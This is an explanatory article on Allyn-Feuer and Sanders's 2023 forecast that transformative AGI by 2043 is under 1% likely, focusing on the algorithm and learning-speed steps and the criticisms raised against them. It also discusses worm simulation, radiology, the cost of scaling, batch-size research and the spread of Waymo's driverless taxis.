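# Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on algorithms and learning speed as bottlenecks to AGI

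## The forecast and its first two steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, estimates the probability that artificial intelligence will be able to take over nearly all human work by 2043. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and carry out about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the arrival of a demanding form of AGI into ten steps, gave each step a probability, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. The first two steps concern software. Somebody must invent the algorithms AGI needs (60%), and AI built on those algorithms must be able to learn its many jobs fast enough to meet the 2043 deadline (40%).

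When they wrote the paper, Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer was director of AI product at the drug company GSK. Sanders had earlier earned a doctorate in applied physics at Stanford and advised semiconductor firms, and Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics. They also cited their forecasting records. Sanders had won a top prize in SciCast, a technology-forecasting tournament with about 10,000 entrants. Allyn-Feuer had predicted in 2016 that cars able to drive without human backup would not be on or near the market by 2021, although several carmakers were then promising that they would be. Both authors expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the following twenty years.

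Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In March 2023 it offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays that might change its mind about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, set two questions, one of which was the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043. They defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do almost every task of economic or strategic value, for about what a human costs or less. The judges' answers ran from about 10% to about 45%, so the paper's 0.4% was about one twenty-fifth of the most sceptical judge's figure.

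Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took that definition literally and called the result "transformative AGI". They set the human cost at $25 an hour. An AI that outthinks every living scientist but costs $1,000 an hour would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that writes excellent software but cannot wire a house. Sanders later said he thought AGI by 2043 was far more likely than transformative AGI by 2043. Much of the gap between 0.4% and other people's estimates comes from this strict definition, even without any disagreement about technology.

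The paper did not win the contest, which received 135 submissions according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who also argued against early AGI, but on the grounds that financial markets do not expect it within 30 years. Schukraft cautioned that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the ten-step forecast.

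### How a machine learns a job

The first two steps depend on a few ideas about training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts to repeat what earned rewards. A chess program can learn this way very quickly because the board, the moves and the result all exist inside the computer. The program plays a game against itself, checks who won, and starts another.

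Learning to bake a soufflé is slow because it relies on sequential feedback. The feedback depends on what the learner did earlier, so each trial has to wait for the result of the one before. If the first soufflé collapses, the cook lowers the oven temperature, then has to see how the second comes out before knowing what to change next. Ten ovens would help somewhat, since the cook could try ten temperatures at once, but the eleventh guess would still have to wait for the first ten soufflés. Parallel learning is the machine equivalent of using ten ovens, with many copies of a system gathering experience at the same time and updating one shared model.

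Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are sample-efficient; a teenager, for example, can learn to drive in tens of hours, while companies building self-driving cars have driven millions of miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A sample-efficient learner is slowed less by sequential feedback because it needs fewer trials.

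Scaling means improving a model by training it in the same way with more data, computation and money. If scaling today's methods is enough to reach AGI, the needed algorithms may already exist. If not, someone still has to invent them.

Sanders explained in the public discussion of the paper that the 60% is the chance that, by 2043, there will be algorithms capable of learning nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. The 40% is conditional on such algorithms existing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry that an AI that had to learn plumbing, management or swimming instruction at a human pace, by trial in the real world, could use up whatever years remained. They concluded that meeting the 2043 deadline depends on finding non-sequential ways to train AI that have no real counterpart in how people learn.

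### The chain and its arithmetic

Each of the ten numbers is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps already have. Multiplying such numbers is a standard rule of probability. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Some readers objected that one may multiply probabilities only when the events are independent, but that restriction applies only to unconditional probabilities. The rule above holds however closely the events depend on each other, provided that every factor takes the earlier events as given. The 46% for chip production, for example, is meant as the chance in a world that already has AGI algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and good cheap robots, where investors would have strong reason to build factories. Sanders said the authors' figure would be much lower without those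 assumptions.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry invents and scales cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
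| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

No single probability looks extreme. Ten steps at about 58% each would give the same result, and even ten steps at 79% would give only 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to yield low odds.

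The algorithms and learning-speed steps multiply to 24%, so together they cut the forecast to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If a critic sets both to 100%, the remaining eight steps still multiply to about 1.7%. A critic who treats the two as a single event, and gives it the lower figure of 40%, gets about 0.7%. Setting only the step for the cost of running AI to 100% has a larger effect than removing both software steps, raising the total to 2.5%. A critic who changes only the algorithms and learning-speed steps therefore can't raise the forecast far above the headline figure of "less than 1%".

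The definition of AGI affects the forecast even more. Schukraft and Favaloro had noted that they were really interested in the danger posed by advanced AI, and one reader argued that a superhuman AI could threaten humanity without being cheap or having robots. Removing the cost and robot steps raises the total probability to about 4%, and also removing chip production raises it to 9%. Sanders accepted that an AI could have great influence by hiring people to act for it, but he objected to counting that as automation because those people would all still be going to work.

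Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also ran their framework for the year 2100. They put the algorithms step at 85% and marked the learning-speed step as not applicable, so they did not think slow learning could stop AI from taking over human work in the long run. With most of a century available, even an AI that learned at a human pace would have time. Their 40% for learning speed therefore depends on the earlier deadline. The overall probability rose roughly a hundredfold, from 0.4% to 41%, mostly because of the other eight steps. Those account for a factor of nearly 30, while the rise from 24% to 85% on software accounts for a factor of about 3.5.

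The learning-speed estimate depends on when the algorithms arrive, because the forecast has a deadline. Sanders agreed that if AGI existed in 2023, the time needed for learning would be no obstacle. If it arrived in 2038, only about four years would remain to train it for nearly every job. The 40% is a kind of average over early and late arrivals, so anyone who expects the algorithms early should raise both software estimates. Raising them to 90% and 80% gives a combined 72%, which raises the probability of the whole chain to 1.2%.

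When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, "without much thought". Ten more years would allow time to build factories, collect training data and learn from slow feedback in the real world. He thought forecasts above 60% for the algorithms were completely reasonable. He was also open to a higher figure for learning speed, on which he described Allyn-Feuer as somewhat more pessimistic.

### Whether the steps belong in a chain

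Many readers objected more to multiplying the probabilities than to any one of them. Several cited what the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. This method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen. The forecaster can go wrong by overlooking other routes to the outcome that make some of the listed stages unnecessary, or by giving the later stages the probabilities they have today because he or she fails to imagine a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded.

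This may not deserve to be called a fallacy. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Yudkowsky had based his case on two examples, and that only one of them, Nate Silver's stage-by-stage argument that Donald Trump would not win the Republican nomination, had clearly failed. Businesses estimate the share of visitors who buy something by multiplying the rates for each stage, and this works better than guessing the total. But a business can measure each stage, while nobody has measured how often AGI algorithms lead to fast learning.

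Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the charge and denied both errors. They said their steps were generic enough to cover any likely route to transformative AGI, and that they had adjusted the later numbers, such as the one for chip production, for a world already on its way there. They invited critics to name a missing route or supply better numbers.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, did both. Ngo first questioned the timing. If the first five steps have about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare worlds where they do happen they probably finish just before the deadline, which leaves wars and pandemics little time to derail anything. Sanders answered that the chain should be read differently: first the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing disrupts progress, then the chance that no disruption pushes a world otherwise on track past 2043. Ngo accepted this reading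 and asked why there was no third term. If extreme events can knock the world off the track, others might knock it on. He called these "rerailments" and suggested an international race for AGI, an expensive superintelligence that supplies scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. With 5% for each, the calculation runs as follows:

- On track if nothing extreme happens: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 1%
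- No derailment, given a world on track: 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 38%
- At least one rerailment, given a world off track: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%
- Total: 0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14.2%

That is more than 30 times the original forecast, though Ngo changed none of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own numbers. The calculation is generous in letting a single boom or race rescue any world that is off track, including one that would otherwise miss by decades. Ngo conceded this, saying that on their numbers a world that is on track is probably only just on track, which makes derailing easier than rerailing. Yet even at 1% for each rerailment, the total is about 3%, eight times the original. Sanders called Ngo's comment great. He wrote that he and Allyn-Feuer had not set aside any probability for such scenarios, and that doing so was very reasonable and would give "much higher numbers". In saying so,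 he accepted that a chain of probabilities with steps for bad surprises but none for good ones will come out low.

Ngo's other complaint bears more directly on the two software steps. He saw better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots as parts of one underlying trend, and thought chip and power production both contributed to that trend and grew because of it. If this holds only for the software steps, it changes the forecast little, as the 0.7% above shows, but it matters a great deal if it holds for all five technical steps. Treating those five as one event with the lowest of their probabilities, 16%, and keeping Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for the five derailments raises the forecast to 6%.

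Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made the same point mathematically. If five quantities each vary around an average, their sum has a one in two chance of beating its own average, but a forecaster who requires all five to beat their averages gets one in 32. Christiano thinks the ingredients of AGI add up in this way, since better algorithms can make up for scarce computing power, and abundant computing power for mediocre algorithms. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had avoided this mistake by multiplying conditional probabilities. Christiano pointed out that conditioning does not answer the objection. One in 32 is the correct chance that all five will do well, but that is the wrong thing to calculate if two or three doing very well would be enough.

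Sanders thought the main disagreement was about how much AI will speed up its own development. If the effect is modest, progress on algorithms, learning, costs and factories stays fairly separate, and the world may look much as he and Allyn-Feuer imagined. If it is large, success in one area leads to success in the others, and the conditional probabilities in their forecast are too low and too independent of each other. Christiano agreed, and expected automated research to bring AGI much closer.

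## Whether the needed algorithms will be invented

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% estimate mainly on four tasks that look far easier than AGI: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm. They granted that AI had made astounding progress on Go, image recognition and protein structure, often through small teams' work. But AI still struggled with walking and driving in 2023 after decades of effort, even though ants walk as soon as they hatch and scientists have trained goldfish to drive. They concluded that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side."

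Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could describe what the missing piece would do, but not what it was. It would let AI cope with unusual situations and learn new jobs without giant datasets for each task, accurate simulations or billions of dollars of engineering. It might be a new network design, a new way of training or building datasets, or an idea outside the usual methods, and they weren't sure it was a single thing. This vagueness was one of their reasons for caution, since researchers who can't state a problem clearly may not know where to look for its solution.

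One reason for optimism was that researchers had invented two major kinds of neural network within the first decade of training on graphics chips, and had twenty years left to find more. Generative adversarial networks produce realistic images by training two networks against each other, and the transformer is the design behind GPT-4 and other language models. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called 60% an optimistic estimate of the chance that the needed algorithms would be invented and found it hard to justify 80%, though they said they wouldn't be surprised if self-driving cars succeeded commercially within the decade.

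The four tasks are a biased sample, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders picked them from those that AI had not yet solved. Sanders also conceded in the public discussion that slow past progress is poor evidence of slow future progress, because exponential growth starts slowly. The argument is strongest if all four failures have the same cause, but the worm and radiology cases suggest that they don't.

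### The worm

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not expect AGI to come from copying brains, but they took the failure to simulate a worm as a sign that an algorithm was missing. The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has only 302 neurons, and they thought modern computers should easily be able to simulate so small a nervous system. Biologists published a map of the connections between its neurons in 1986, and in 2011 a community project called OpenWorm set out to simulate the whole animal. Its leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that simulated worms still could not crawl or eat.

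Simulated worms can now crawl. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found that OpenWorm's model can move in basic ways but does not yet follow chemical trails, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. A newer model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail inside a body with 96 muscles. The neurons receive sensory feedback from the body, and the worm moves in a realistic zigzag. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, describes a simulated worm that uses sensory feedback to move towards attractive targets, much as real worms do.

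Progress seems to be slow because of a shortage of measurements. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how quickly each one passes on a signal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. One team stimulated neurons one by one and tracked the effects across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their direct connections. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, an important type of signalling chemical, and no simulation includes them.

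Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 seconds of brain activity. Predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) likewise lists incomplete biological data among the main barriers to simulating large nervous systems.

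Even a perfect algorithm often couldn't fill the gaps using only recordings of a worm behaving naturally, because many different models would fit those recordings equally well. To choose among the models, researchers need to stimulate neurons and see what happens. Few people are doing this work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on simulating brains of any kind.

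Realistic movement doesn't show that a simulated brain is accurate. Tuthill and three colleagues connected the worm's wiring map to a simulated fruit fly's body, in an experiment described in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the worm's neural activity into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, though worms have no legs, and the team called the result "biologically meaningless". The study appeared two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a news report in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter.

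A new wiring map of the male fly's nervous system then inspired many online videos in which fly brains seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. Mineault calls a full loop through an intact wiring map a "research-grade problem".

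Copying a brain therefore remains hard, but the sphinx shows that existing algorithms can make a simulated body walk without an accurate copy of one. The slow progress in simulating the worm is evidence of how little biologists can measure, and only weak evidence about whether AI lacks an algorithm it needs.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Seven years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that radiologists regularly used AI tools and that US regulators had approved about 200 of them. These tools helped radiologists with their work but had not replaced them. Job postings for radiologists were rising, and a professional society had reported a worldwide shortage.

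High test scores misled people partly because the tests were flawed. If researchers divide scans at random between training and testing, scans of the same patient can end up in both groups, and a model may do well partly because it has seen that patient before. Datasets also contain too many of the scans that are easiest to collect, and studies with good results are more likely to be published.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took a deeper explanation from Kevin Fischer, who had won one of the first approvals for machine learning in radiology. Fischer said that radiologists have a three-dimensional mental model of the brain and know how it responds to injury. He said they can learn to recognise a rare condition from a single example, and that nobody knew how to build an AI that could do the same. This gap in sample efficiency supports the case for a missing algorithm.

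But Fischer also pointed out that radiologists spend much of their time discussing findings with other doctors, that every hospital restricts access to its own data, and that medical regulation slows the adoption of any new technology. The data restrictions and regulation would still hold back an AI that read scans perfectly. Radiologists' job prospects are therefore a poor measure of how good the algorithms are, and the ten-step forecast already has a separate step for delays caused by regulation.

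In 2025, when the United States still had a shortage of radiologists, Hinton said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had been talking only about reading images. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew the broader lesson that outsiders underestimate the detail in other people's work. They cited a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected AI to take longer to master AI research than all human tasks, which is impossible because AI research is one of those tasks.

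### GPT-4 and the limits of scaling

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues in an appendix that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, should not make people expect AGI soon. GPT-4 beat most humans on most standardised tests and could solve problems unlike any in its training data. But it could not keep learning over time, and it had little self-knowledge or ability to plan, reflect or search through possible solutions. Chatbots were also unreliable in ways that testing missed. A charity for people with eating disorders withdrew one within days because it gave advice that could worsen anorexia. The charity said it had not seen such advice in thousands of test conversations.

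AI companies soon made progress on planning and reflection. In September 2024, fifteen months after the paper, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models". Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length, notice mistakes and try another approach before answering. Programmers now give long coding tasks to AI agents built on such models. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said fixing GPT-4's weaknesses would take time and possibly new breakthroughs, so reasoning models are consistent with their view. But an advance this large, so early in the twenty years they were considering, is a reason to put the probability that the needed algorithms will be invented above 60%.

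The appendix also argues that AI can't keep improving at its past rate by scaling alone. It breaks progress into three factors:

AI performance = (performance per operation) × (operations per dollar) × (dollars)

Better algorithms and data raise the first factor, and better chips raise the second. The third is how much people are willing to spend, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it had mattered as much as the other two. They compared AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, with PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. AlexNet's makers trained it on two graphics cards for a few days, at a cost of perhaps $3 to $10. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips for more than a thousand hours, at an estimated cost of $9 million to $23 million. PaLM's training used 5 million times as much computation as AlexNet's and cost about a million times as much, so on these rough figures cheaper computing accounted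 for a factor of only about five.

A developer can increase spending from $1 to $1,000 by renting a few chips. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion requires new data centres, power plants and chip factories, along with years of planning and contracts between companies that can't be sure the investment will pay off. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore predicted that spending growth would slow and that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a model by 2030. They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that his company was not training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

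Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made an arithmetic error when they wrote that a model costing a million times as much as PaLM would cost about $1 trillion. The correct figure is $9 trillion to $23 trillion. This makes another million-fold increase even less plausible than they claimed, but it also makes $1 trillion a smaller increase over PaLM's cost than they thought. If spending on the largest model grew a million-fold in ten years, or about fourfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030.

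The trillion-dollar prediction could come true even if spending grew very fast. If spending rose threefold a year from PaLM's level, the largest model of 2030 would cost roughly $60 billion to $150 billion, thousands of times as much as PaLM. Slower growth in spending would limit AGI only if AGI needed more than that and improvements in algorithms and chips did not make up the difference.

### Better algorithms or more computing power

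Christiano was unsure what the 60% measured, even after Sanders specified "realistic" amounts of time and computing power, because he thought computing power could make up for mediocre algorithms. He guessed that the methods of 2013, with far more computation and some fiddling, could do more or less anything that AI did in 2023. When a self-driving car fails, people can't easily tell whether its algorithm is bad or just needs more computing power, because they only see how the algorithm performs on the computers they have.

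The formula in the appendix supports the same conclusion. It multiplies the three factors, so an algorithm that gets twice as much out of each operation helps exactly as much as doubling the budget. If this held without limit, no particular invention would be necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders evidently thought it did not, since they expected the GPT approach to need new breakthroughs to reach AGI.

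Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's computing power strengthens Christiano's objection. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and calculated that an AGI needing that much would have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023. Self-driving cars and radiology programs had nowhere near that much computing power. If human skills require it, even an excellent algorithm would have failed at these tasks, so the failures are weak evidence that an algorithm is missing. The forecast also has a separate step for the cost of computing, to which it gives only 16%. Lowering the algorithms estimate because of failures that expensive computing may explain counts the same problem twice.

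The worm doesn't fit Christiano's explanation. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even at the upper estimate of 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain, a proportional share for the worm's 302 neurons is less than 4 trillion operations per second, which a single good graphics card can supply. Zanichelli and colleagues say that consumer hardware is enough to simulate the worm. More computing power would not have helped OpenWorm much, because the project lacked data.

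A commenter in the discussion took Christiano's view to its extreme by imagining a physically impossible training run of 10⁵⁰ operations, more than 300 trillion times the largest run that Sanders mentioned as a possible requirement for early AGI (3 × 10³⁵ operations). The developers would train an enormous model to predict all the data humans have ever produced and to win every computer game ever made, then give it some further training on the tasks they cared about. The commenter put the chance that this would produce AGI at 80% with the algorithms of 2023 and 50% with those of 2013.

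Sanders put the probability of AGI on the first try at 0.0%, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. He said that to count as AGI, the model would have to do more than memorise its data or exploit bugs in the games. It would have to learn skills that barely appear in the data, and to plan and revise its work despite being trained only to predict what comes next. The commenter replied that AGI will come if the compute is there, arguing that GPT-4's training was already similar, that existing data covers basically everything humans can do, and that people also become intelligent by learning to predict what they see and pursuing goals.

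Nobody can run the experiment, but the disagreement affects how to interpret the 60% estimate. The commenter thinks every increase in computing power reduces how much researchers still have to invent. If so, the chance of having good enough algorithms by 2043 depends on chips and spending, which the forecast treats as later steps. Sanders thinks somebody must still find a new method, however large the computers become.

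Reasoning models offer some support for the commenter. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but it produced strong general reasoning only when developers applied it to language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. Combining the two required invention, though less than creating the wholly new kind of algorithm that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought was missing.

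## Why learning from real-world feedback may be slow

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that even if researchers invent algorithms that learn as well as people do, AI could still miss the 2043 deadline, because people learn slowly. People acquire nearly every valuable skill through sequential feedback, starting with walking and talking and, in skilled professions, finishing about thirty years later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask the reader to imagine raising a child strapped to a chair, with nothing but films, sounds, tastes and massage. It is hard to believe that any selection of these would let the child one day stand up, speak, and go off to college.

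A faster computer can learn more from each result, but it doesn't make the next result arrive sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would need much less practice than people. Humans take far longer to grow up than almost any other animal, despite strong evolutionary pressure to do it quickly.

Copying saves a lot of training time. Once one AI has the equivalent of a high-school education, its developers can copy it and have the copies study every subject at once. They can then copy an AI with a doctorate in medicinal chemistry to fill hundreds of jobs. Training a whole workforce therefore takes only as long as the longest single education, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that at 20 to 30 years. They expected the hardware for human-scale models to appear only shortly before 2043, so the AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073. They gave developers a 40% chance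 of avoiding this delay by taking sequential, real-world trials out of training, and added that the figure "may be an overestimate".

The 2073 date is probably too late even for an AI that learns exactly as people do. Someone with 20 years of full-time experience has worked about 40,000 hours. An AI that practised around the clock could match that in under five years, where the feedback doesn't depend on human working hours. Training could also begin before AI is cheap. An AI that costs $1,000 an hour is 40 times too expensive to count as transformative, but ten years of continuous experience for one copy would cost about $88 million, a modest price for a worker that the developer can then duplicate.

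### What "learn faster than humans" means

In their summary table, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe this step as inventing "a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans". In the text, they make a different claim, that developers must find a way to train AI without sequential reinforcement learning. Several critics responded to the claim in the table. One pointed out that language models learn language faster than children do, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch, reached superhuman play in three days.

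Both examples are correct, but neither refutes the argument in the text. A language model can learn from existing writing without acting and waiting for a result. AlphaGo Zero had to act, but the computer supplied the result of each game immediately. Sanders replied that learning some things quickly doesn't show that AI will learn everything quickly, and he gave driving as a counterexample.

Another critic answered that training a driving network probably takes less time than a teenager's driving lessons, and that the teenager has already spent years learning to recognise objects. Sanders said the slow part was the whole cycle rather than the training run. A company has to put cars on the road, collect data, retrain the network, and send the cars out again to collect different data.

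Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer had also allowed for AI with superhuman sample efficiency but did not think it certain.

### What extra kitchens can do

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that some learning can run in parallel, such as testing a hundred soufflé recipes in a hundred kitchens. They described a skill as a tree of smaller skills, in which AI can explore many branches at once but can't easily speed up its progress along a long one. Human teachers can also limit the pace, since a manager explaining how to restock shelves doesn't talk faster when a thousand copies of an AI are listening.

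McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured a similar trade-off in neural networks. A network learns in steps. At each step it processes a batch of examples, and the training program works out which adjustment would have improved the results on average. With a small batch, chance differences between examples make that average unreliable. With a very large batch the average is almost exact, and further examples add little. The trade-off follows this formula:

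(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps and E is the total number of examples. Smin is the fewest steps that could ever be enough, however large the batches. Emin is the fewest examples that could ever be enough, however many steps the network takes. If B kitchens each bake one soufflé per round, then E = B × S, and the formula becomes:

S = Smin + Emin/B

Suppose, purely for illustration, that learning to bake a good soufflé takes at least 10 rounds and at least 100 soufflés.

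| Kitchens | Rounds | Soufflés baked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 10,100 |

The first nine extra kitchens cut the time by more than four-fifths. The next 90 cut the remaining time by slightly less than half and raise the number of soufflés used more than fivefold. Adding more kitchens can never bring the total below ten rounds. McCandlish and colleagues call the turning point, here ten kitchens, the critical batch size, which equals Emin divided by Smin.

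The formula fitted most of their training runs well, on tasks from recognising handwritten digits to playing Atari games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a simple image task to at least 10 million for the team video game Dota 2, although they could not measure the whole trade-off for Dota. It usually grew at least tenfold during training, so extra copies help an advanced learner more than a beginner.

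On harder tasks, each trial gives a noisier signal, so the learner needs more trials in total. Harder tasks also tend to have larger critical batch sizes, so a complicated job could use millions of copies, which seems to favour the critics. Those copies can run the additional trials, but they don't reduce Smin, the number of rounds that must happen in sequence.

The formula is a limited guide to learning a job because it leaves out how long a round lasts, which might be an hour for a soufflé and a year for a business plan. It also describes a learner that makes many small adjustments. A cook who understands why a soufflé collapsed can skip several rounds, and the AI might too, since this step of the forecast assumes it learns as well as a person.

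Later research supports the diminishing returns but differs on where they begin. McCandlish and colleagues had predicted the critical batch size from noise in the feedback. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly by continuing to train partly trained language models with batches of different sizes, and found that the noise method had underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues also trained a model with small batches at first and larger ones later, and it did slightly better than the original model with 43% fewer steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns, however, that the largest batch a developer can manage may be a wasteful choice if it exceeds the critical size.

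Those language models learned from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate its own experience, and a similar trade-off appears. *Two Clocks* (2026) found that when each round contained more attempts, language models needed more attempts in total to reach the same target. Larger rounds can still save time because fewer rounds may be needed. If making each round eight times as large doubles the total number of attempts, the number of rounds falls by three-quarters.

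### Driving as a test case

Driving was Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main example of slow feedback. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played 44 million games in nine hours. By 2023 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had worked on driving for 14 years, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that it still had not matched human drivers on performance or cost. Companies can gather experience from real cars only at the speed of traffic, and they must pay people to supervise the cars and label the recordings. Crashes give the clearest feedback, but no company can let its cars crash often enough to collect much of it. Simulation helps, but a realistic simulator needs a good model of the world, which is much of what the company is trying to build.

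Forecasters had repeatedly underestimated how long self-driving cars would take to arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed 31 predictions made from 1940 onwards and judged 27 of them too optimistic. The other four had not yet come due. Investors were losing confidence after companies had spent about $100 billion in a decade. Uber and Lyft had given up developing their own self-driving cars, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had shut down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought nobody was better placed to judge the technology than these companies and their investors.

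Waymo did better than the pessimistic investors expected. In September 2026 it opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It opened in Las Vegas within two weeks. In October it added almost 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Waymo's researchers also reported in 2025 that, in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places.

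In 2017, Christiano guessed that the public would be able to hail driverless taxis in 10 to 20 US cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one, and he lost a bet. Waymo alone reached that range about three years late.

The last stage of Waymo's entry into an American city is now short. In July 2026 Holt reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. About two months later the service was open to the public in all four. The timing depends on permits as well as learning. California's regulator approved the San Diego service less than three weeks before it opened, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

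Entering a new country takes much longer. Waymo began testing in Tokyo in 2025, where its cars must handle left-hand traffic and narrower streets, and it hopes to launch there in 2027 (Herger, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, 2026). It planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but by the middle of that month it still had no permit (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, 2026). In Germany it was only about to start mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Other companies do run driverless taxis outside the US, such as Baidu, which has operated them in the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing since 2022, but that doesn't show that one system can move quickly from country to country.

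Such moves matter because of a list that Sanders gave in 2023 of what would change his mind by 2030:

- Robotaxis that still struggled with crowded car parks and rare situations would make him more pessimistic about AGI.
- Robotaxis that were common across the United States but rare elsewhere would match his expectations.
- Cars that beat people on many measures, including speed and choice of route as well as crashes, would make him more optimistic.
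- Cars that quickly learned new signs and rules, so that services spread rapidly across all countries, would surprise him and make him much more optimistic.

So far, events are closest to what Sanders expected. Robotaxis are spreading city by city in the United States and have made slow progress abroad. In 2023, Sanders also thought a tourist would almost certainly drive better than a self-driving car in an unfamiliar American city, and he gave the tourist a 75% chance of still being better in 2030. Waymo opens in new cities quickly, but that doesn't settle the comparison, because it tests its cars in each city first, while a tourist can drive on the first day.

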